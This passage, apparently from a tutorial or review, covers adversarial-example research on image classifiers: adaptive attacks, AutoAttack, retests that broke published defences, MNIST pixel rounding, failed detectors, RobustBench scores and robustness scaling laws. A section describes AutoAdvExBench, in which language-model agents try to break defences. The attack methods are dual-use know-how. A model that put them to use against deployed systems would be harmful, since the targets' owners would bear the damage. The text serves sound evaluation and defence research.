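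Failing a check is good evidence that something is wrong with the test, but passing every check proves little. Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass, and they note that Mądry and colleagues, whose defence has lasted, did not satisfy every check. They put more weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Researchers tuned the default settings of existing attacks against earlier defences, so a new defence may defeat those attacks by accident.

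### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt

Researchers increasingly reported following this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all had faced an adaptive attack in the original paper. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for the whole field. But they chose them before knowing the results, and every paper had passed expert review.

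Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. The defences' creators had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others had chosen the wrong loss function for the attack to maximise. If the function can reach its maximum on an image that the model classifies correctly, even a perfect search can fail.

An attack on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs needs yet another goal. The attacker can pick an ordinary picture of another class, then perturb the original image until the network's internal values match those of the ordinary picture. The detector then has little basis for rejecting the perturbed image.

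The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and targeting those was enough. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

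### AutoAttack

A month later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a test that runs without any human choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observe that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Their test, AutoAttack, has four parts:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, and resumes from the best point so far. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
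2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The different loss in the second attack deals with a numerical form of masking. Suppose someone multiplies the score of the two-feature classifier by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the point (0.6, 0.4) now scores 300, and the logistic formula gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of cross-entropy with it. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids the problem by dividing one difference between class scores by another. In its basic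 form it is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network in the tests by Croce and Hein kept an accuracy of 89.5% under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-DLR.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This matters because different attacks often break different images. k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input can change the output abruptly. Its creators had reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The four attacks, in the order above, reduced this to 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%, or 18.5% combined. FAB had no effect, since 79.3%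 was the network's accuracy on clean images. The attack without gradients did best, which is one of the warning signs on the checklist.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than an attack with 180 restarts. Adversarially trained networks usually lost only a few points. For example, the robust accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

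Fixed attack settings helped because researchers who test their own defences have an interest in the attack failing, and would otherwise choose its steps, its loss and when to stop it. Fixed settings also make scores comparable, which allowed RobustBench to rank defences. However, Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### A defence that did well under AutoAttack

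*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds the stack to one network. Small classifiers score the classes from the network's inner layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these scores so that no single layer can decide the answer. CrossMax subtracts each layer's top score, then each class's top score across layers. For each class, it then outputs a high-ranking score (the third-highest in the released code) instead of the highest or the average.

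The defence needed no adversarial training, and its creators tested it with AutoAttack, including the version for randomised models. It was also encouraging that an attack starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat" produced something like a cat, as attacks on robust networks often do.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each attack from the fourth row down extends the one above it.

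| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The figures come from only 100 test images, so the sampling error on 11.3% is about six points either way, which is small compared with a fall of fifty points. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while searching for the perturbation, a step that AutoAttack doesn't include and that required knowing the defence used CrossMax.

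An existing test would have shown that the attack used in the original evaluation was too weak. The test retrains the last layer of a network so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack. A sound attack should always succeed, but this one succeeded 60% of the time.

In an earlier version of the retest, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy near zero, but their attack could change images by more than the 8/255 limit. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change had reached about 30.5/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected their figures. Their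 new attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals.

Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. This is compatible with the corrected 13.8% for the public version, and well below the 47.9% that AutoAttack gave. He also objects to the attack budget of 8/255. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and the audience picked the same wrong answers from a short list. Two chosen pictures are weak evidence, but if such cases were common, some successful attacks at this budget would have changed the true label, and measured robust accuracy would be too low.

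### Can a language model do the retesting?

Careful retesting takes expert time, and far more defences exist than experts willing to attack them. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures whether a language-model agent can do this work, which Tramèr and colleagues had said could not be automated. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers for defences against adversarial examples, then used software and manual review to select 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of effort. They kept 51 working implementations from 46 papers and added 24 defences from a self-study course that rewrites published defences as short, clear exercises.

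For each defence, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and the customary perturbation budget (8/255 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and must return altered images. It succeeds if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. This score is objective but strict on the agent, since an attack that removes less than half of a defence's accuracy counts as a failure even if it refutes the creators' claim. A success does not prove that the published defence is broken, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

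General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the agent broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 6 or 9 of the 51 research implementations (the paper gives both figures). With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 of the exercises (54%) and 11 of the research implementations (about 21%).

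Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations, mostly before it could try a gradient-based attack. It got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable, so in 29 of the failures it had no gradient to follow. FGSM then worked on 13, and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

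Masked gradients caused many of the remaining failures. In one case the agent replaced a defence's hard-to-differentiate step with a made-up gradient that just summed the pixels. This looked like BPDA, but the gradient did not point towards an adversarial example. The scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to later models, which program better. Skill with old code would remove the most common obstacle, but the agent would still have to recognise when a gradient is misleading.

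## Which robustness results are peculiar to MNIST?

Adversarial training, the defence that has best survived retesting, does much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The defended networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker was allowed much smaller changes to the image on CIFAR-10. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the best clean accuracies on the two datasets differ by less than three percentage points. Much of the difference in robustness arises because nearly all of MNIST's pixels are close to pure black or pure white.

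### Rounding away an attack

If black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7. A classifier that first rounds every pixel at 0.5 returns both to their original values, which removes the attack's effect on them before they reach the network. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the threshold.

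| Original pixel | Values within the attacker's reach | Rounded value before the attack | Can the attacker flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1 | No |

MNIST has few grey pixels, and most of them lie along the edges of strokes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) plot the pixel values in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* and find two peaks, around 0 and 1, which is why rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 hardly affects clean accuracy. If 50 of a digit's 784 pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can change at most 50 of the rounded values that reach the network. Without rounding, the attacker could change all 784.

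This protection is real because almost every MNIST pixel starts far from the rounding threshold, whereas the rounding defence in the two-feature example only hid the gradient.

CIFAR-10's colour values cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so many of them start near the 0.5 threshold. At a budget of 8/255, the attacker can flip any value within about 0.03 of it. If the values were spread evenly, this would be 6.3% of an image's 3,072 values, or about 193. Each flip changes a value by 1, and about half the flips would go in the direction the attacker wants, for a useful total of about 96. Without rounding, the attacker could get the same total by moving all 3,072 values by 8/255. Rounding would therefore gain nothing on average, and it would reduce a colour photograph to eight colours. Rounding to more levels preserves more of the picture but puts more values near a threshold.

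### Adversarial training compared with rounding

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, compared the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with an ordinary network that rounds its input. They also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, and their own model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). For each norm, they ran many attacks and counted an image as broken if any attack succeeded. The table gives the remaining accuracy and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

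| Model | Clean | L∞ budget 0.3 | L2 budget 1.5 | L0 budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
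| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Rounding alone raised robust accuracy under the L∞ norm from 0% to 64% and matched adversarial training on the median perturbation. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not much better than rounding. That is fair for the median, but it understates the benefit of adversarial training at the usual budget of 0.3, where adversarial training leads by 24 percentage points.

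However, 0.3 is the budget that Mądry and colleagues trained for. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trained networks of the same design at several budgets. The network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4, and the one trained at 0.2 had only 6% at 0.3. According to Schott and colleagues, a test at 0.35 would have put ABS with rounding well ahead of adversarial training.

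Rounding offers little protection under the L2 norm because the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Moving a black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to flip nine of them (√(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5). The same budget can flip 225 edge pixels that start at 0.4. Under the L0 norm, the attacker can turn a black pixel fully white. Training against L∞ attacks made the network easier to fool in this way. For half of the test digits, changing four or fewer pixels was enough to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with nine for the ordinary one.

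Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is weaker under the L2 norm than first reported. They found that the median L2 perturbation needed to fool it was above 5, but Schott and colleagues got a median of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified, using only the model's chosen class. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 88% under gradient-based PGD and 37% under the Boundary Attack. The gap looks like gradient masking, although the network's L∞ robustness is genuine.

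### A model that draws digits

ABS classifies a digit by trying to draw it. For each class, Schott and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short list of numbers, the code. One network can draw only 0s, another only 1s, and so on. Given a test image x, the model searches for the best drawing in each class c and computes the score

score_c(x) = max over codes z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

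where G_c(z) is the drawing that code z produces, ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance, σ sets how much a mismatch counts, and the penalty discourages unusual codes. To find the maximum, the model tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The class with the highest score wins.

The score changes only gradually as the image changes, so a small enough perturbation is guaranteed not to change the answer. Suppose the best drawing of a 4 is at distance 3 from the image and the best drawing of a 9 is at distance 5, and ignore the penalties. A perturbation of L2 size ε can increase the first distance to at most 3 + ε and reduce the second to no less than 5 − ε, so the answer cannot change until ε reaches 1. With the penalties included, Schott and colleagues calculate an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on the test set, against 0.48 for the best earlier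 method they cite. The median distance found by attacks is much larger, at 2.3, but attacks can miss smaller perturbations that would change the answer, so the true figure may lie between the two.

Successful attacks on ABS often produce images that look partway between two digits, which a person would expect to be confusing. Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues could also generate unrecognisable images that the ordinary and adversarially trained networks each classified as a "1" with more than 90% confidence. They could not do this with ABS.

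But without rounding, ABS has a robust accuracy of only 8% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The 77% in the table therefore depends on MNIST's near-binary pixels as well as on the drawing method. Schott and colleagues also warn that the model's internal search blocks ordinary gradients, which may have given it an unfair advantage. They designed an attack specifically for ABS, which moves the image in small steps towards the best drawing of another class, and released the model for others to test. Tramèr and colleagues repeat the original figures for its accuracy under ordinary attacks, so their paper is not an independent check. The method also has not carried over to photographs, as a preliminary version reached only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

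### Changing the pixels and keeping the task

Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 cannot isolate the effect of pixel values, because the datasets also differ in subject, size and colour. Ding and colleagues therefore altered the pixel values within each dataset. They blurred MNIST digits to add grey around the strokes, and they pushed CIFAR-10's values towards 0 and 1, which they call saturation:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

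At p = 2 the image stays the same. At p = 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.09. The objects remain easy to recognise. For each version, Ding and colleagues trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way.

Ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to p = 16. With adversarial training, raising p to 16 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.0%. At p = 1, which moves pixel values towards the middle, robust accuracy was 33.0%. The 36-point gain at p = 16 came from the pixel values alone, since the training method, the budget and the objects in the pictures were the same. Brightening or darkening the photographs also changed robust accuracy considerably.

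Blurring MNIST had a smaller, opposite effect. Robust accuracy at 0.3 was 89.6% on the most heavily blurred digits. To check whether blurring had simply made the digits more alike, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original digits until the average distance between classes matched that of the blurred ones. Robust accuracy was 94.9% on these digits and 98.5% on rounded digits with reduced contrast, so distance between classes does not explain the whole effect.

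They also tested whether the differences between datasets arise because pixel values are bounded. A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker, so an attacker has fewer possible perturbations for a pure black and white image. The differences remained when they let the attack move pixels outside the valid range, and they report finding no complete explanation.

Rounded MNIST also makes robustness much easier to prove. Using one certified training method, Ding and colleagues obtained a network with 97.65% clean accuracy and a proof that its error under attack is at most 3.00%. With the same method on the original digits, they could prove only that the error was at most 37.70%.

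Fashion-MNIST is a useful check because its pictures of clothing contain many shades of grey. Ding and colleagues also made a black-and-white version that keeps only the outlines.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

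The outlines are harder to classify because they contain less information, but adversarial training works much better on them. So how hard a dataset is to classify is a poor guide to how hard it is to defend.

Pixel values also affect how much training data a robust classifier needs. According to Ding and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues compared artificial data whose features each take one of two values with artificial data whose features vary continuously around a class average. The amount of data needed to learn a robust classifier differed greatly between the two.

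The thresholding example suggests why. If features have only two values and an attacker can change each one by less than half the gap between those values, rounding restores the original input exactly. A classifier that is accurate after rounding is therefore also robust. Rounding can't restore continuous features this way. A classifier trained on few examples gives small accidental weights to many irrelevant features, and an attacker can exploit them all at once. Training on more examples shrinks these weights.

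The experiments on real images only partly fit this account. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy stopped improving after about 27,000 training images on the MNIST variants, but was still rising on the CIFAR-10 variants when they used the whole training set. Heavily saturated CIFAR-10 did not level off as rounded MNIST did, although both have near-binary pixel values, so the content of the images matters as well.

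### Detectors that failed on CIFAR-10

Some researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten such detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one. They also tried a strong attack that was not designed to evade detection. The table shows how four of the detectors performed against it.

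| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class | Caught 98.5% | Caught 70%, but also rejected 40% of clean images |
| Principal components | Clear difference from clean images | No detectable difference |
| Density estimation | Worked | In 80% of cases, rated the adversarial image more typical than the original |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the network | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |

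Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel created the principal-component detector. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns had unusually large weights in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An ordinary attack leaves faint grey specks on the border, which the detector picked up.

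A rule that rejects any digit with grey in its border would probably have worked about as well as the detector. An attacker can evade both the rule and the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that attacks confined to the earlier patterns escaped detection. CIFAR-10's photographs fill the whole frame, so they have no empty border in which the detector could find changes.

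Density estimation, by Feinman and colleagues, compares the network's internal values for an image with those for training images of the predicted class. With h(x) as the output of the last hidden layer, the density is

density(x) = average over training images s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

The detector rejects images with a low density, and on MNIST it offered real protection. An attack designed to evade it still succeeded, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the change. Carlini and Wagner explain that the detector in effect checks for nearby training examples, an approach already known to help on MNIST. In tests by Schott and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 53% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, more than the adversarially trained network.

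The detector in the last row of the detector table is an exception to the pattern. It caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so MNIST is not always the easier dataset to defend. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists recommendations by Carlini and Wagner, including that researchers should test detectors on datasets besides MNIST.

### When the label changes and the answer stays the same

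Robust accuracy assumes that true labels stay fixed within the budget, and rounding also shows how this assumption can fail. If an attacker adds strokes at a brightness of 0.45 to a handwritten 1, a person may see a 4, but rounding at 0.5 erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs "1". Jacobsen and colleagues built examples like this, in which two different digits become identical after rounding. They use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image changed in a way that alters what a person sees but not the model's output. A standard test of robust accuracy would count that output as correct.

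Tramèr and colleagues measured how often this can happen on MNIST. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for similar training digits of other classes, after slightly rotating, shifting, stretching or resizing the training digits. For the L∞ attack, it moved each pixel's value towards that of the chosen digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For the L0 attack, it changed only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the label. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

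Forty people then labelled the images, half of which were unaltered. The attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |

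The 55% may be too high, because Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 of the 100 digits kept their label and that people disagreed on another 18, which leaves only 48.

These results limit meaningful robust accuracy. If 21% of digits can take on a new label within a budget of 0.3, no classifier can be right about every allowed version of more than 79% of digits. The adversarially trained network scores 88% at this budget, so for at least 9% of digits it would be wrong about an image that the test counts as a success. The exact overlap is uncertain because the sampling error with 100 digits is about eight points either way, but a better label-changing attack could only lower the 79% ceiling.

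Zhang and colleagues (not the group that retested the ensemble defence) had proved that their network classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer will stay the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

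The next table gives the share of successfully relabelled images on which each model agreed with people.

| Model | L∞ budget 0.3 | L∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounding | 0% | 8% |

The percentages come from only about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so small differences mean little. But every defended network, even one trained at 0.2, was more vulnerable to these attacks than the ordinary network, and networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often.

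Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such networks still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is so tidy that crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and hardly changes under a perturbation of 0.4, but it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful and brought the networks closer to human judgement, though networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the ordinary one.

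### What MNIST can still test

MNIST is still useful for studying what robustness means because people rarely disagree about its digits. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so when they disagreed about an altered digit or gave it a new label, the attack was almost certainly the reason. Comparing images pixel by pixel also makes some sense for centred digits, which allowed a simple program to find these attacks.

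A network that rounds its input keeps 64% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 without any adversarial training, so a new defence that scores about the same is no improvement. Tests under the L2 and L0 norms are more informative because rounding helps much less there. Researchers limited to small images can also repeat the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, where rounding would destroy much of the picture and adversarial training leaves a gap of 16 points between clean and robust accuracy.

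## What does a CIFAR-10 robustness score mean?

CIFAR-10's photographs lack the near-binary pixels that make MNIST easy to defend, so researchers mostly compare defences on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the highest score on RobustBench was 73.71%, achieved by a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). This network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, makes it misclassify another 1,997, which leaves 7,371 classified correctly.

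### What the leaderboard accepts

Croce and colleagues, who created the leaderboard, accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. This excludes defences that round their input, such as thermometer encoding.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. This excludes defences with random components.
- It runs no search of its own while classifying. This excludes Defense-GAN and ABS, which both search for the best generated image.

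A defence that breaks these conditions has to be tested with an attack designed for it, and a standard test doesn't include one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, because a defence of an excluded kind can't be listed even if it is sound.

Entrants must publish a paper and hand over the trained network, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They also invite outsiders to try stronger attacks, and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. This happened with k-winners-take-all. When the organisers gave the gradient-free attack 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

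### From 44% to 73.71%

The table lists the scores of some leading RobustBench entries. Most of the networks are WideResNets, and the two numbers in their names give their depth in layers and their relative width. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
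| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues. The 9-point gain in the next row came from a different training loss, TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty for answers that change under attack. The best entry that uses only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images scores 58.09%. So better training methods and networks account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2018, and the other 16 came with additional images and larger networks.

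Some papers entered several networks, which helps to separate these causes. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87% when trained with additional photographs and 57.14% without them. In 2021, they trained three networks with 100 million generated images. The smallest scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%. Network size therefore matters a good deal when there are enough training images.

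The quality of generated images seems to matter too. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used the same kind of network with half as many generated images and scored 70.69%, 4.6 points higher. Its images came from a newer diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Other training settings may also have differed, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

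RobustBench lists networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, presumably because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10's training set. Filtering the leaderboard for entries without extra data therefore still returns one trained on 300 million generated images.

### Higher scores that did not hold

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, gives the top score as 75.28%, the AutoAttack result for MeanSparse. MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. A stronger attack using BPDA, the method for getting past operations with no useful gradient, lowered the score to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second. The table compares MeanSparse and another add-on, a neural ODE block, with the networks they were added to.

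| Add-on and dataset | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

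In all four cases the add-on seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack reduced accuracy below that of the original network. The first three rows come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. The neural ODE result comes from attacking the original network and transferring the adversarial examples.

This is a reason for caution about a newer claim. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% after replacing the last layer of the record network. The new layer compares the network's internal values for an image with a typical point for each class. It calculates those points partly from the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on the rest of the batch. The usual definition of robust accuracy treats each image separately. Wang acknowledges that the design obstructs gradients, and also tests it with gradient-free attacks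 and with attacks through two substitutes that are easier to attack. The original network scored 74.1% in the same paper, so the claimed gain is 2.3 points, and clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. Until someone else attacks this defence, 73.71% is the better-supported record. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest network on the leaderboard still dated from 2024.

### A scaling law for robustness

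Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing could close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the loss on test images, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. N is the number of network parameters and D the number of training images. As N or D grows, its term shrinks towards zero, but E′ remains.

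Both B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues measure quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. Their expressions simplify to

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

They first fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 training runs on their best generator (eight networks, five dataset sizes). Then they held these values fixed and fitted ζ and ε to runs on three other generators. The formula predicted the losses well for two generators not used in the fitting, but it fitted poorly when they included their worst generator. A more complicated formula that could handle all seven generators led to similar conclusions.

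The fitted floor is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76. The floor for perfect images corresponds to an accuracy close to 90%, so the formula predicts that even with unlimited computing, the network would misclassify about one attacked image in ten.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and dataset size. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. The largest network in the fitting runs, trained on 100 million images, would need about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. With perfect images, the best network size grows as the 0.48 power of the computing and the best dataset size as the 0.52 power. With 100 times as much computing, it is therefore best to train a network about 9 times as large on about 11 times as many images.

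By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger network. This is good evidence that the formula works near the range where they fitted it.

Their best-known estimate is that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced graphics processors. This estimate is less reliable because it extends the curve to about a billion times more computing than their record network used (a little over 10²¹ operations). A small error in the fitted floor or exponents would change the answer enormously, and the two formulas differ slightly on the floor for perfect images (0.48 and 0.52). All the networks were also WideResNets with one style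 of adversarial training, and a better design could follow a different curve. The fit does support the conclusion that making these networks bigger takes a great deal of computing to gain a few more points.

### Attacked images that people get wrong

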